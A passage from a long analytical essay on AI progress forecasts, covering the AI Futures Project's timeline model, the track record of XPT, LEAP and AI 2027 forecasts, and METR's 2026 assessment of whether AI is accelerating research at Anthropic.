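How much more confident he should be depends on whether the methods could all be wrong for the same reason. If each method's typical error is 12 months and the errors are independent, the average of the three has a typical error of about seven months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is still about 11 months, so the extra methods hardly help. The errors are probably quite strongly correlated, because the same person chose all the inputs, and someone who expects fast progress may lean slightly towards it in each of them. The three methods also use the same model for how quickly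 effective compute will grow. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, although Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before setting his inputs.

Another reader noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not moved closer together as Kokotajlo's date for top-expert-dominating AI approached. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. If the past two years of AI progress were strong evidence about when AI will surpass people, two close colleagues who had studied it should have come closer to agreeing.

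### How long the later steps take

In December Kokotajlo trusted the model's date for the automated coder more than its forecast of the later steps, because so few people had studied how AI might improve itself. The August version corrected one clear omission. A better algorithm helps only after a company has trained a model with it, but the earlier simulation let improvements take effect immediately. In the earlier example where *s* is 2, the sixth doubling would take only 2.8 months. If training a new model takes three months, the doublings can't get shorter than that unless training speeds up. The change made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland and colleagues added that they might have missed similar delays.

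Some evidence pointed the other way. Halstead reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If AI already has good taste when it becomes an automated coder, the second stage will be short. After seeing P-Zero's work, Lifland also raised his estimate of how fast taste improves. Kokotajlo's estimate was already higher, so he left it unchanged. Taste on checkable tasks may be easier to acquire than the taste to choose a research direction for the next year.

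### The authors' own corrections

All three authors adjust the model's output. In December Lifland set his median for the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model's. He mainly wanted to allow for unknown mistakes, because his instinct to do the same with the previous model had turned out well. He also thought data might be scarcer than the model assumes. The model treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms, an assumption that could fail where AI cannot learn well from artificial data. His final distribution was wide, with a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after 2085.

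Lifland shortened the model's times for the later steps because the simulation leaves out AI's help with chip design, chip production and the wider economy. AI might also turn to research that needs many researchers but little computing. The model gave a 43% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence in under three years. Lifland, one of the best-known forecasters of fast progress, raised this to 60% in December, which still left a 40% chance that it would take three years or longer.

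In August, Halstead thought the model's forecast was overconfident, and lowered the probability of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. One reason was that AI might lack good judgement about evidence, or might not reliably do what its users want. If developers cannot fix such problems as fast as they improve technical skill, uplift could grow more slowly. But Halstead also expected more investment in computing than the model assumed, which was a reason to expect an earlier date.

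Halstead adjusted the speed of takeoff in both directions. To allow for steps in real research that the model leaves out, Halstead gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum interval between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI. To allow for faster chip production, Halstead capped the interval at two, five or ten years or left it uncapped, each with equal probability. Halstead acknowledges that these are round numbers chosen by intuition. They are still better than making no adjustment, which would assume that the omitted factors have no effect.

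### What changed in November

Three months later, METR estimated that AI was already making Anthropic's progress considerably faster. Lifland and colleagues responded with several quick forecasts of when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's runs in which AI makes progress at 1.7 times the old speed in November 2026 | February 2027 |
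| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the exponential growth of self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

A superhuman AI researcher is a more demanding milestone than an automated coder, yet three of these dates are earlier than the May 2028 date that the simple model gave in August for an automated coder. The latest date is based on uplift, the measure the authors preferred three months earlier. They think this date could be too late because uplift may grow faster than exponentially, or too early because staff may exaggerate their uplift.

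The February date is the least reliable. In the August model, a speed-up this large had less than a 4% chance, so the forecast relies on a small and unusual group of simulations that match the new estimate. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic's progress may resemble those runs, but the model may also be wrong in a way that makes all its runs misleading. Lifland and colleagues looked for such an error but could not reach a firm conclusion. They also found that the forecast moves later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in those runs than in most of the runs that match November alone.

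A 1.7-fold increase in the overall pace is much more impressive than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because staff who work faster still have to wait for experiments. This is why the estimate changed the forecasts so much, and why they would move back a long way if much of the speed-up turned out not to come from AI.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months. He thinks automated research would then fit so much progress into a year that AI would match the best experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 at the latest. For most of 2026 he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and he had argued for a year and a half that AI's poor ability to learn on the job was holding it back.

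The speed of progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 it struggled with high-school competitions. It won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel infers that once AI has some initial success in a field where it can check its own answers, it can go from poor to superhuman in a few years.

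A common reply is that mathematics is more than proof. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel accepts this, but points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also thinks they matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so they can value a new concept more than a hundred solved problems. AI companies mostly want models that work better, and will use a trick that nobody understands. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes the transformer could have been invented two years earlier, and Patel notes that many researchers were already using attention, the transformer's central mechanism. If so, an AI that combined existing ideas might find many such improvements.

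This is a good argument that AI research needs less originality than the best mathematics does. The comparison is weaker when it comes to testing ideas. A computer can check a proof with little computing power, but testing an idea for training AI may require a long and expensive training run, especially if the idea helps only at large scale. Thousands of AI agents can attempt a theorem at once, but if they were doing AI research, they would have to share the same chips for their experiments. Progress in AI research could therefore be much slower than in mathematics even if AI were equally good at both.

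Another objection is that AI research is not really checkable, because someone first has to choose a measure of success that the AI cannot game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that good measures already exist. In pretraining, researchers measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen. They could also test how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI trained only on pre-1700 texts can work out general relativity. Patel adds that good learning methods tend to be useful well beyond the tasks they were invented for. Researchers built the transformer for translation, for example, and it later proved good at generating images.

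Patel thinks current AI is still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve famous problems, but he thinks it could not do his video editor's job. However, GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, and he expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as separates the two models. On this view, AI can take over AI research while still narrow and become general afterwards, as Kokotajlo also expects.

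Data might still hold AI back. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from better ways to filter text and generate artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without being experts in law or medicine, so an automated AI researcher probably could too. That answers the objection for pretraining, but AI companies also pay experts in many fields to build simulated workplaces where models can practise, which suggests that the companies cannot yet get everything they need from their own researchers. To match the best experts in every field by 2030, AI would have to learn to build those environments itself, or learn well enough from ordinary experience not to need them.

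## How well past forecasts of little change and of fast change have done

Some forecasts of little change and of fast change are now old enough to check. The most careful set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts alone and then in teams, with rewards for accuracy and for explaining their reasons well. They last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

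### What forecasters expected in 2022

So far 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known answers, including four about how well AI would do on tests. Three of the four were about MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

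| Result by mid-2025 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A 9% forecast is not wrong just because the event happens, since about one in 11 such events should. But all four of these results happened, which is more worrying. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and one in 500 by the experts'. However, all four depended on the same improvement in language models, so anyone who underestimated it was likely to be surprised four times. If the least likely result guaranteed the other three, the chance would be 2.3% by the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% by the experts'. The true figures are somewhere in between. That is strong evidence that the superforecasters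 expected too little progress, and fair evidence that the experts did too.

Yet across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Assuming no change works well for both, so that rule could do well overall while failing badly on AI. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there is only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend rule.

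The forecasters expected too much of two climate technologies, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times as high, and the experts' was 60 times as high. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. A company can release a better language model to the whole world at once, whereas a carbon-capture industry has to build plants one by one. This difference may explain why the forecasters erred in opposite directions on AI and climate technology, although two climate questions are weak evidence.

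The longer-term forecasts have not yet resolved. The median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" by 2060 and the median expert by 2046. To qualify, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test with a hostile judge, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn a difficult Atari game within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the AI experts gave 9%, though only five of them answered.

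During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%. The superforecasters nevertheless did worse at forecasting results on the AI tests. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two sides hardly changed each other's minds about long-term risks, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Forecasters who were more accurate in the short term did not tend to hold any particular view of those risks either, so the results so far don't show whose long-term forecasts to believe.

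Superforecasters have since become much less sceptical. Soon after the tournament, they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, defining AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something equally transformative. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the superforecasters' medians implied about a 40% chance by 2047. LEAP's definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

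### LEAP's forecasts for mathematics and time horizons

The LEAP panel started in June 2025, when anyone following AI knew about ChatGPT and reasoning models, but it still expected too little progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the experts' median forecasts that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem: a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. AI solved one in 2026 and helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, two months later. The experts disagreed a lot, however. A quarter of them gave at least even odds by 2030, while another quarter gave less than 30% even by 2040.

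Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) still had a median of December 2035 in June 2026. Only 17 people had made forecasts, and the question requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Someone who expected a proof within a year could reasonably have added time for peer review, but hardly nine years.

LEAP's question about time horizons is easier to score, because METR publishes a number. METR calculates the 80% horizon from a fitted curve rather than observing it directly. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula as

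80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 10 hours and *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is 2.5 hours. If *β* is 0.8, it is only about 1.8 hours. The estimate for a leading model is also rough because, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges, few of the tasks are too hard for the latest models.

In spring 2026, LEAP asked people to forecast the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview before the survey closed, so the public's forecast was already too low. The experts' forecast would be right only if the record rose by less than 10% in the rest of the year. If the record kept doubling every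 seven months from May, it would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of the year.

The experts expected AI to keep improving at its long-run rate. They forecast a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December, which means doubling about every seven months, almost exactly the average that Kwa and colleagues had measured since 2019. Their forecast was low because recent progress was faster than that average.

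The experts' median date of 2030 for an eight-hour horizon is harder to defend. If that means the middle of 2030, the horizon would take three and a half years to grow from 3.4 hours to eight, or nearly three years per doubling. The experts' medians therefore follow the trend for eight months and then imply growth about a fifth as fast. The medians come from two separate questions, so they may not describe any one person's view, and a panellist might expect falling investment to slow growth, but nothing in the record of time horizons suggests such a slowdown.

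Another test is LEAP's forecast of when AI will beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which measures forecasting accuracy. The median dates, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* now reports a probable draw. The institute last collected human forecasts for the test in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which runs the professional superforecasters' work for clients, disagrees with the finding. Its *Not So Fast* says that AI has not equalled its forecasters in that work, though it admits that the sample is small. None of the three forecasts has been met, because they were for AI to beat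 superforecasters rather than draw with them, but the public's date now looks late.

### The dispute over slow, moderate and rapid progress

Murphy and colleagues also described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and can review the literature on almost any topic as well as a capable PhD student. It rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people in most fields.

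Critics objected that the slow scenario was far too advanced to be the lowest option. One put the chance of AI that capable by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%, and worried that calling it "slow" would push people towards higher forecasts. A co-author of the report replied that panellists only had to choose the closest match, so those who expected less could still choose "slow". The co-author also said that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

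The events of 2026 count against both the critic and the slow scenario. AI now finds new solutions to very difficult problems, which the scenario rules out even for 2030, but the household robots it predicts may still be years away. Because the scenario combines almost no change in science with a good deal of progress in robotics, someone who chose it might have expected AI either to stall or to improve for years.

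The second dispute was about what the answers meant. LEAP had asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but the first version of the paper reported the answers as probabilities, with the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance that AI would stay near its current level. A predicted vote share can differ greatly from a probability, since a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

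Two panellists can expect the same vote share even if one thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as the other does. If a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 10% to report it wrongly if it doesn't, the expected vote share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%. Another panellist who agrees on the 80%, but thinks rapid progress has only a 5% chance and expects 21% of the panel to report it wrongly, also arrives at 24%. Some panellists probably answered a different question, and at least one superforecaster later admitted doing so.

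The institute defended asking about the panel's verdict because experts in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and it can score forecasts of the verdict. But it accepted the criticism of its wording and now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The 28% figure has the same problem, so planners would be wrong to cite it as the experts' probability that AI will stall.

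### Forecasts of fast change

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story from August 2021, is the best-known success among forecasts of fast change. It described popular chatbots more than a year before ChatGPT, and AI assistants in wide use by 2026. Some developments came sooner than it predicted. Kokotajlo expected AI to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero program already played as well as the better human players in 2022. One good forecast is limited evidence that its author has a reliable method, because people remember the forecasts that turned out well and forget the rest.

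*AI 2027* is a better test because its authors were already well known when it came out in April 2025, and people began checking it immediately. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the story's pace. At 75%, the 16 months since publication would have covered 12 months of the story, which would put the story about four months ahead of events and a forecast of no change 12 months behind.

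The result depends on which predictions are counted. *AI 2027*'s authors grade their own predictions, and in August they left out the older ones, including those about test scores in mid-2025, some of which were wrong. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* pointed out that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, was 75%, while *AI 2027* had predicted 85% by the end of that month. *AI 2027*'s fastest curve for time horizons put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and the record was still 1.5 hours the following April.

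*AI 2027* was least accurate about politics and public attention. It predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a national priority. The authors agree that this does not seem to have happened. The survey they had chosen to measure how much the public thinks about AI showed no progress, and they called this their biggest error. They also thought security at leading American companies was worse than they had predicted. Their estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close, since one comparison put the gap at four months.

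Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has been wrong in both directions. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought AI might make unusually fast progress that year, perhaps reaching a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run. Progress was faster than the historical trend, but not as fast as Greenblatt had thought it might be. Greenblatt lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, but lowered the chance by 2033 only from 50% to 45%.

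A few months later, Greenblatt's trend-based prediction was too slow. Redwood Research had extrapolated an 80% time horizon of about three hours by the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview passed that in May.

### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. According to *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark repeated this in August, saying that such a system would be "buildable" by the end of 2026 and that many copies of it would be running in 2027. In late 2025 Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. The prediction has not yet failed by the test Redwood proposed, which would count it as false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not automate any of the kinds of work that the description of powerful AI implies.

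Redwood Research also worked out what should happen in 2026 if Anthropic was right. AI would make research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March, almost three times by June and five times by September. By December it would do virtually all research engineering without people. The average fourfold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported in April was ahead of this schedule, while Kokotajlo's estimate of a twofold speedup in August was behind it. By October or November, AI would also usually complete huge software projects that are easy to check. Redwood Research reported during 2026 that AI could often do so.

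AI can now prove new theorems, which is one part of Anthropic's description of powerful AI. But meeting the whole description in early 2027 would take extraordinarily fast progress. Even the AI Futures forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher only in 2027, and powerful AI would also have to excel in most other fields.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to have moved his date for powerful AI back a little. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that powerful AI was likely if AI kept improving with more computing power for "only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. In September, he was quoted in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) as expecting "quite scary" abilities within six months to a year. Nobody could score that forecast, because people disagree about what is scary.

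Amodei's earlier predictions about code also came true late, if at all. He expected AI to write 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest, and perhaps essentially all of it by about March 2026. Redwood Research judged that the 90% prediction had not come true on time, and in June 2026 Amodei claimed only that AI wrote most of the code at major AI companies. Elon Musk's forecast missed by more. He wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would exceed any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025.

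### Which baseline suits which question

The no-change baseline has been much too low for AI's test scores and time horizons. The trend baseline has done far better, though recently it has mostly been too low as well. Forecasts based on the long-run trend were too low in both 2025 and 2026, but those that added a sudden jump in 2025 were too high. On this record, the best starting point for a forecast a year ahead is the trend of the last year or two, with wide margins. The record covers too few years to show that the same method works a decade ahead.

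Forecasts of no change have done much better on unlikely events and on anything that requires governments or large industries to act. In those cases, forecasts of fast change have usually been too early, as with carbon capture and China's national AI project. Mathematical prizes are an exception, because a good enough AI can achieve the result without waiting for an institution to change. The useful distinction is therefore whether better AI alone can bring about the outcome.

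In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a member of the panel says AI's abilities are growing faster than people are using them. He expects self-driving vehicles to take over nearly all of their market eventually, but to provide less than 7% of trips by 2027, because companies must expand city by city and deal with new regulations in each one. His forecast uses the trend baseline for ability but assumes nearly unchanged institutions for adoption.

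The unchanged-institutions baseline has been tested the least. The tournament and LEAP have produced few results about laws, companies or international relations, and the miss on China shows only that one large change had not happened within 16 months. Forecasts of when AI will match top experts have no direct track record. They depend both on how fast AI's measured abilities rise, which forecasters have underestimated, and on how much of the remaining work those measurements leave out. The trend baseline's successes are evidence about how fast measured abilities rise, but they provide little evidence about how much work the measurements omit.

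## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

If AI is already speeding up its own development, it will improve faster than it has recently, and even the trend baseline will be too slow. The best evidence so far covers only one company. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

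The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores for them.

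In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old pace.

METR's staff had not expected this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. That makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its result.

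### What the index measures

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A plain average of benchmark scores would be misleading, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and newer models usually take harder ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a way around this, which Epoch AI used to build a similar index for mathematics. Each model has an ability *θ*, and each question has a difficulty *b* and a number *a* for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The probability that a model answers correctly is

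1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty is right half the time, and a model two units better is right 88% of the time. Researchers find the values that best fit all the results at once, so they can compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026 even if the two took few of the same tests.

After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The scale has no natural unit, so the measured speedup also depends on how far apart the scale places different benchmarks. Suppose Anthropic's models took one year to get from mastering benchmark A to mastering benchmark B, and another year to get from B to C. The pace was steady if the step from B to C is as large as the step from A to B, and it doubled if the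 second step is twice as large.

Researchers therefore have to assume something about how difficulty is distributed. METR's alternative analyses gave values from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of these analyses fitted the data about equally well.

METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the gap:

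- Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. If its recorded pace rose from 10 points a year to 19, the ratio is 1.9. But if the true earlier pace was 13.6 points, the ratio is only 1.4.
- Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In that case the competitors' scores exaggerate what their models can do, and 1.9 is the better guide to Anthropic's progress.

The first explanation would make the acceleration smaller, while the second would not change it. Public scores alone cannot show which is right. Tests that no developer had seen would help, because models tuned to the familiar benchmarks should do worse on unseen tests.

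### AI progress had already sped up in 2024

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, including straight lines, exponentials and curves that reach infinity on a particular date, and tested how well each curve predicted later results from earlier ones. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures, which were Epoch's own index, METR's 50% time horizon and a mathematics index. Two straight lines fitted these three best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

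The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. But the three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training.

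AI assistance can hardly explain an acceleration that began in 2024. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that the acceleration started at least 18 months before AI coding tools helped researchers. Popst suggests that it came instead from companies rapidly scaling up expensive new training methods from a very low base. Such growth slows once the methods take up a large part of the budget.

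METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This only partly answers whether AI is speeding up AI research, because a new method could also bring quick gains without more computing power.

The 2024 acceleration also affects METR's comparison, because its baseline starts in March 2024, about six months before the first reasoning models. Suppose Anthropic's progress became 2.5 times as fast in September 2024, in line with Epoch AI's finding. The average pace over METR's 19-month baseline would then be about twice the pace before September. A pace 1.9 times that average would be only about 1.5 times the pace over the rest of the baseline. Anthropic's own history may have been different, but Brinsa also says that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make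 the later rise look larger than it is.

### A single jump or a faster trend

Anthropic's results with Mythos Preview were so far above the earlier trend that they alone could have produced most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz says someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos, with no change in pace before or after. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in that model to human efforts.

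A one-off jump and a faster trend can look the same for a year. If the old pace was 15 points a year, a one-off jump of 13.5 points would bring the first year's gain to 28.5, which is 1.9 times the old pace. The next year's gain would return to 15. If the trend had instead become 1.9 times as steep, the gain would be 28.5 in both years.

Scores from newer, unreleased models make a single jump less likely. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, whereas a return to the old trend after Mythos should have lowered it. METR dated each model by when most of Anthropic's employees could use it, so it could include models that the company never released. The higher estimate is fairly good evidence that the faster pace lasted at least into the autumn, but it is based on only a few models, and outsiders cannot test the unreleased ones.

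### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. If the pace was about the same all year, those other factors must have faded as AI's contribution grew. That could happen, since one-off improvements run out, but it is a more complicated explanation than AI driving the acceleration from the start.

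AI's effect depends on how large the acceleration is and what share of it AI caused. The table applies two possible shares to METR's range of estimates.

| Overall pace, relative to before October 2025 | AI's effect alone, if it caused 80% of the increase | AI's effect alone, if it caused half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 1.95 |

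The third row gives the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues used when they moved their forecasts to 2027. The first two rows would have given them much less reason to do so.

Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of the speedup comes from AI. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

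If AI really has doubled the overall pace, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If each normally provides half of it and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double.
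2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power is unchanged, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of researchers' productivity. Improving algorithms three times as fast therefore takes nine times the productivity.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

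Cotra allows for a range of assumptions and estimates an uplift of perhaps 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in October. The calculation is very sensitive to its starting point, which makes the match less impressive. If AI has raised the overall pace by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2, the first two steps give an uplift of about 2.6 instead of 9.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Cotra, the missing material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz says the analysis of possible bottlenecks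 is missing too.

METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check.

Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the question. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them. But publication would let other experts test METR's 80% figure against the same data. For now, outsiders can partly check the size of the acceleration, but they mostly have to trust METR that AI caused it.

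### Experiments with and without AI

A randomised experiment can separate the effect of AI from other causes. In the first half of 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they intended to do, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The result is out of date because the tools are now very different, but it was a useful warning that a popular tool can slow down the people who choose it.

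METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less, though neither reduction is clearly different from zero. Kokotajlo weighed these results, as speed-ups of about 1.2 and 1.04, against the staff survey.

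The experiment ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine others that take ten hours each with or without AI. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, a 1.2-fold speed-up. If the developer holds back the 20-hour task, the measured speed-up is zero.

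Other problems were harder to correct. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task took. Some did different work when they had AI, or wrote more tests and documentation, so comparing times missed differences in the work done. METR concluded that AI had probably begun to speed developers up, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes its next experiment, a pilot in which all participants had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both made by Anthropic. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

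Participants could not hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. But the pilot measured the gain from a better model, not the total gain from AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast at this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. The pilot also counted only the time people spent actively working. The task suits AI well because a computer can immediately measure whether a script runs faster, while a researcher deciding which experiment to run next month has no such measurement to go by.

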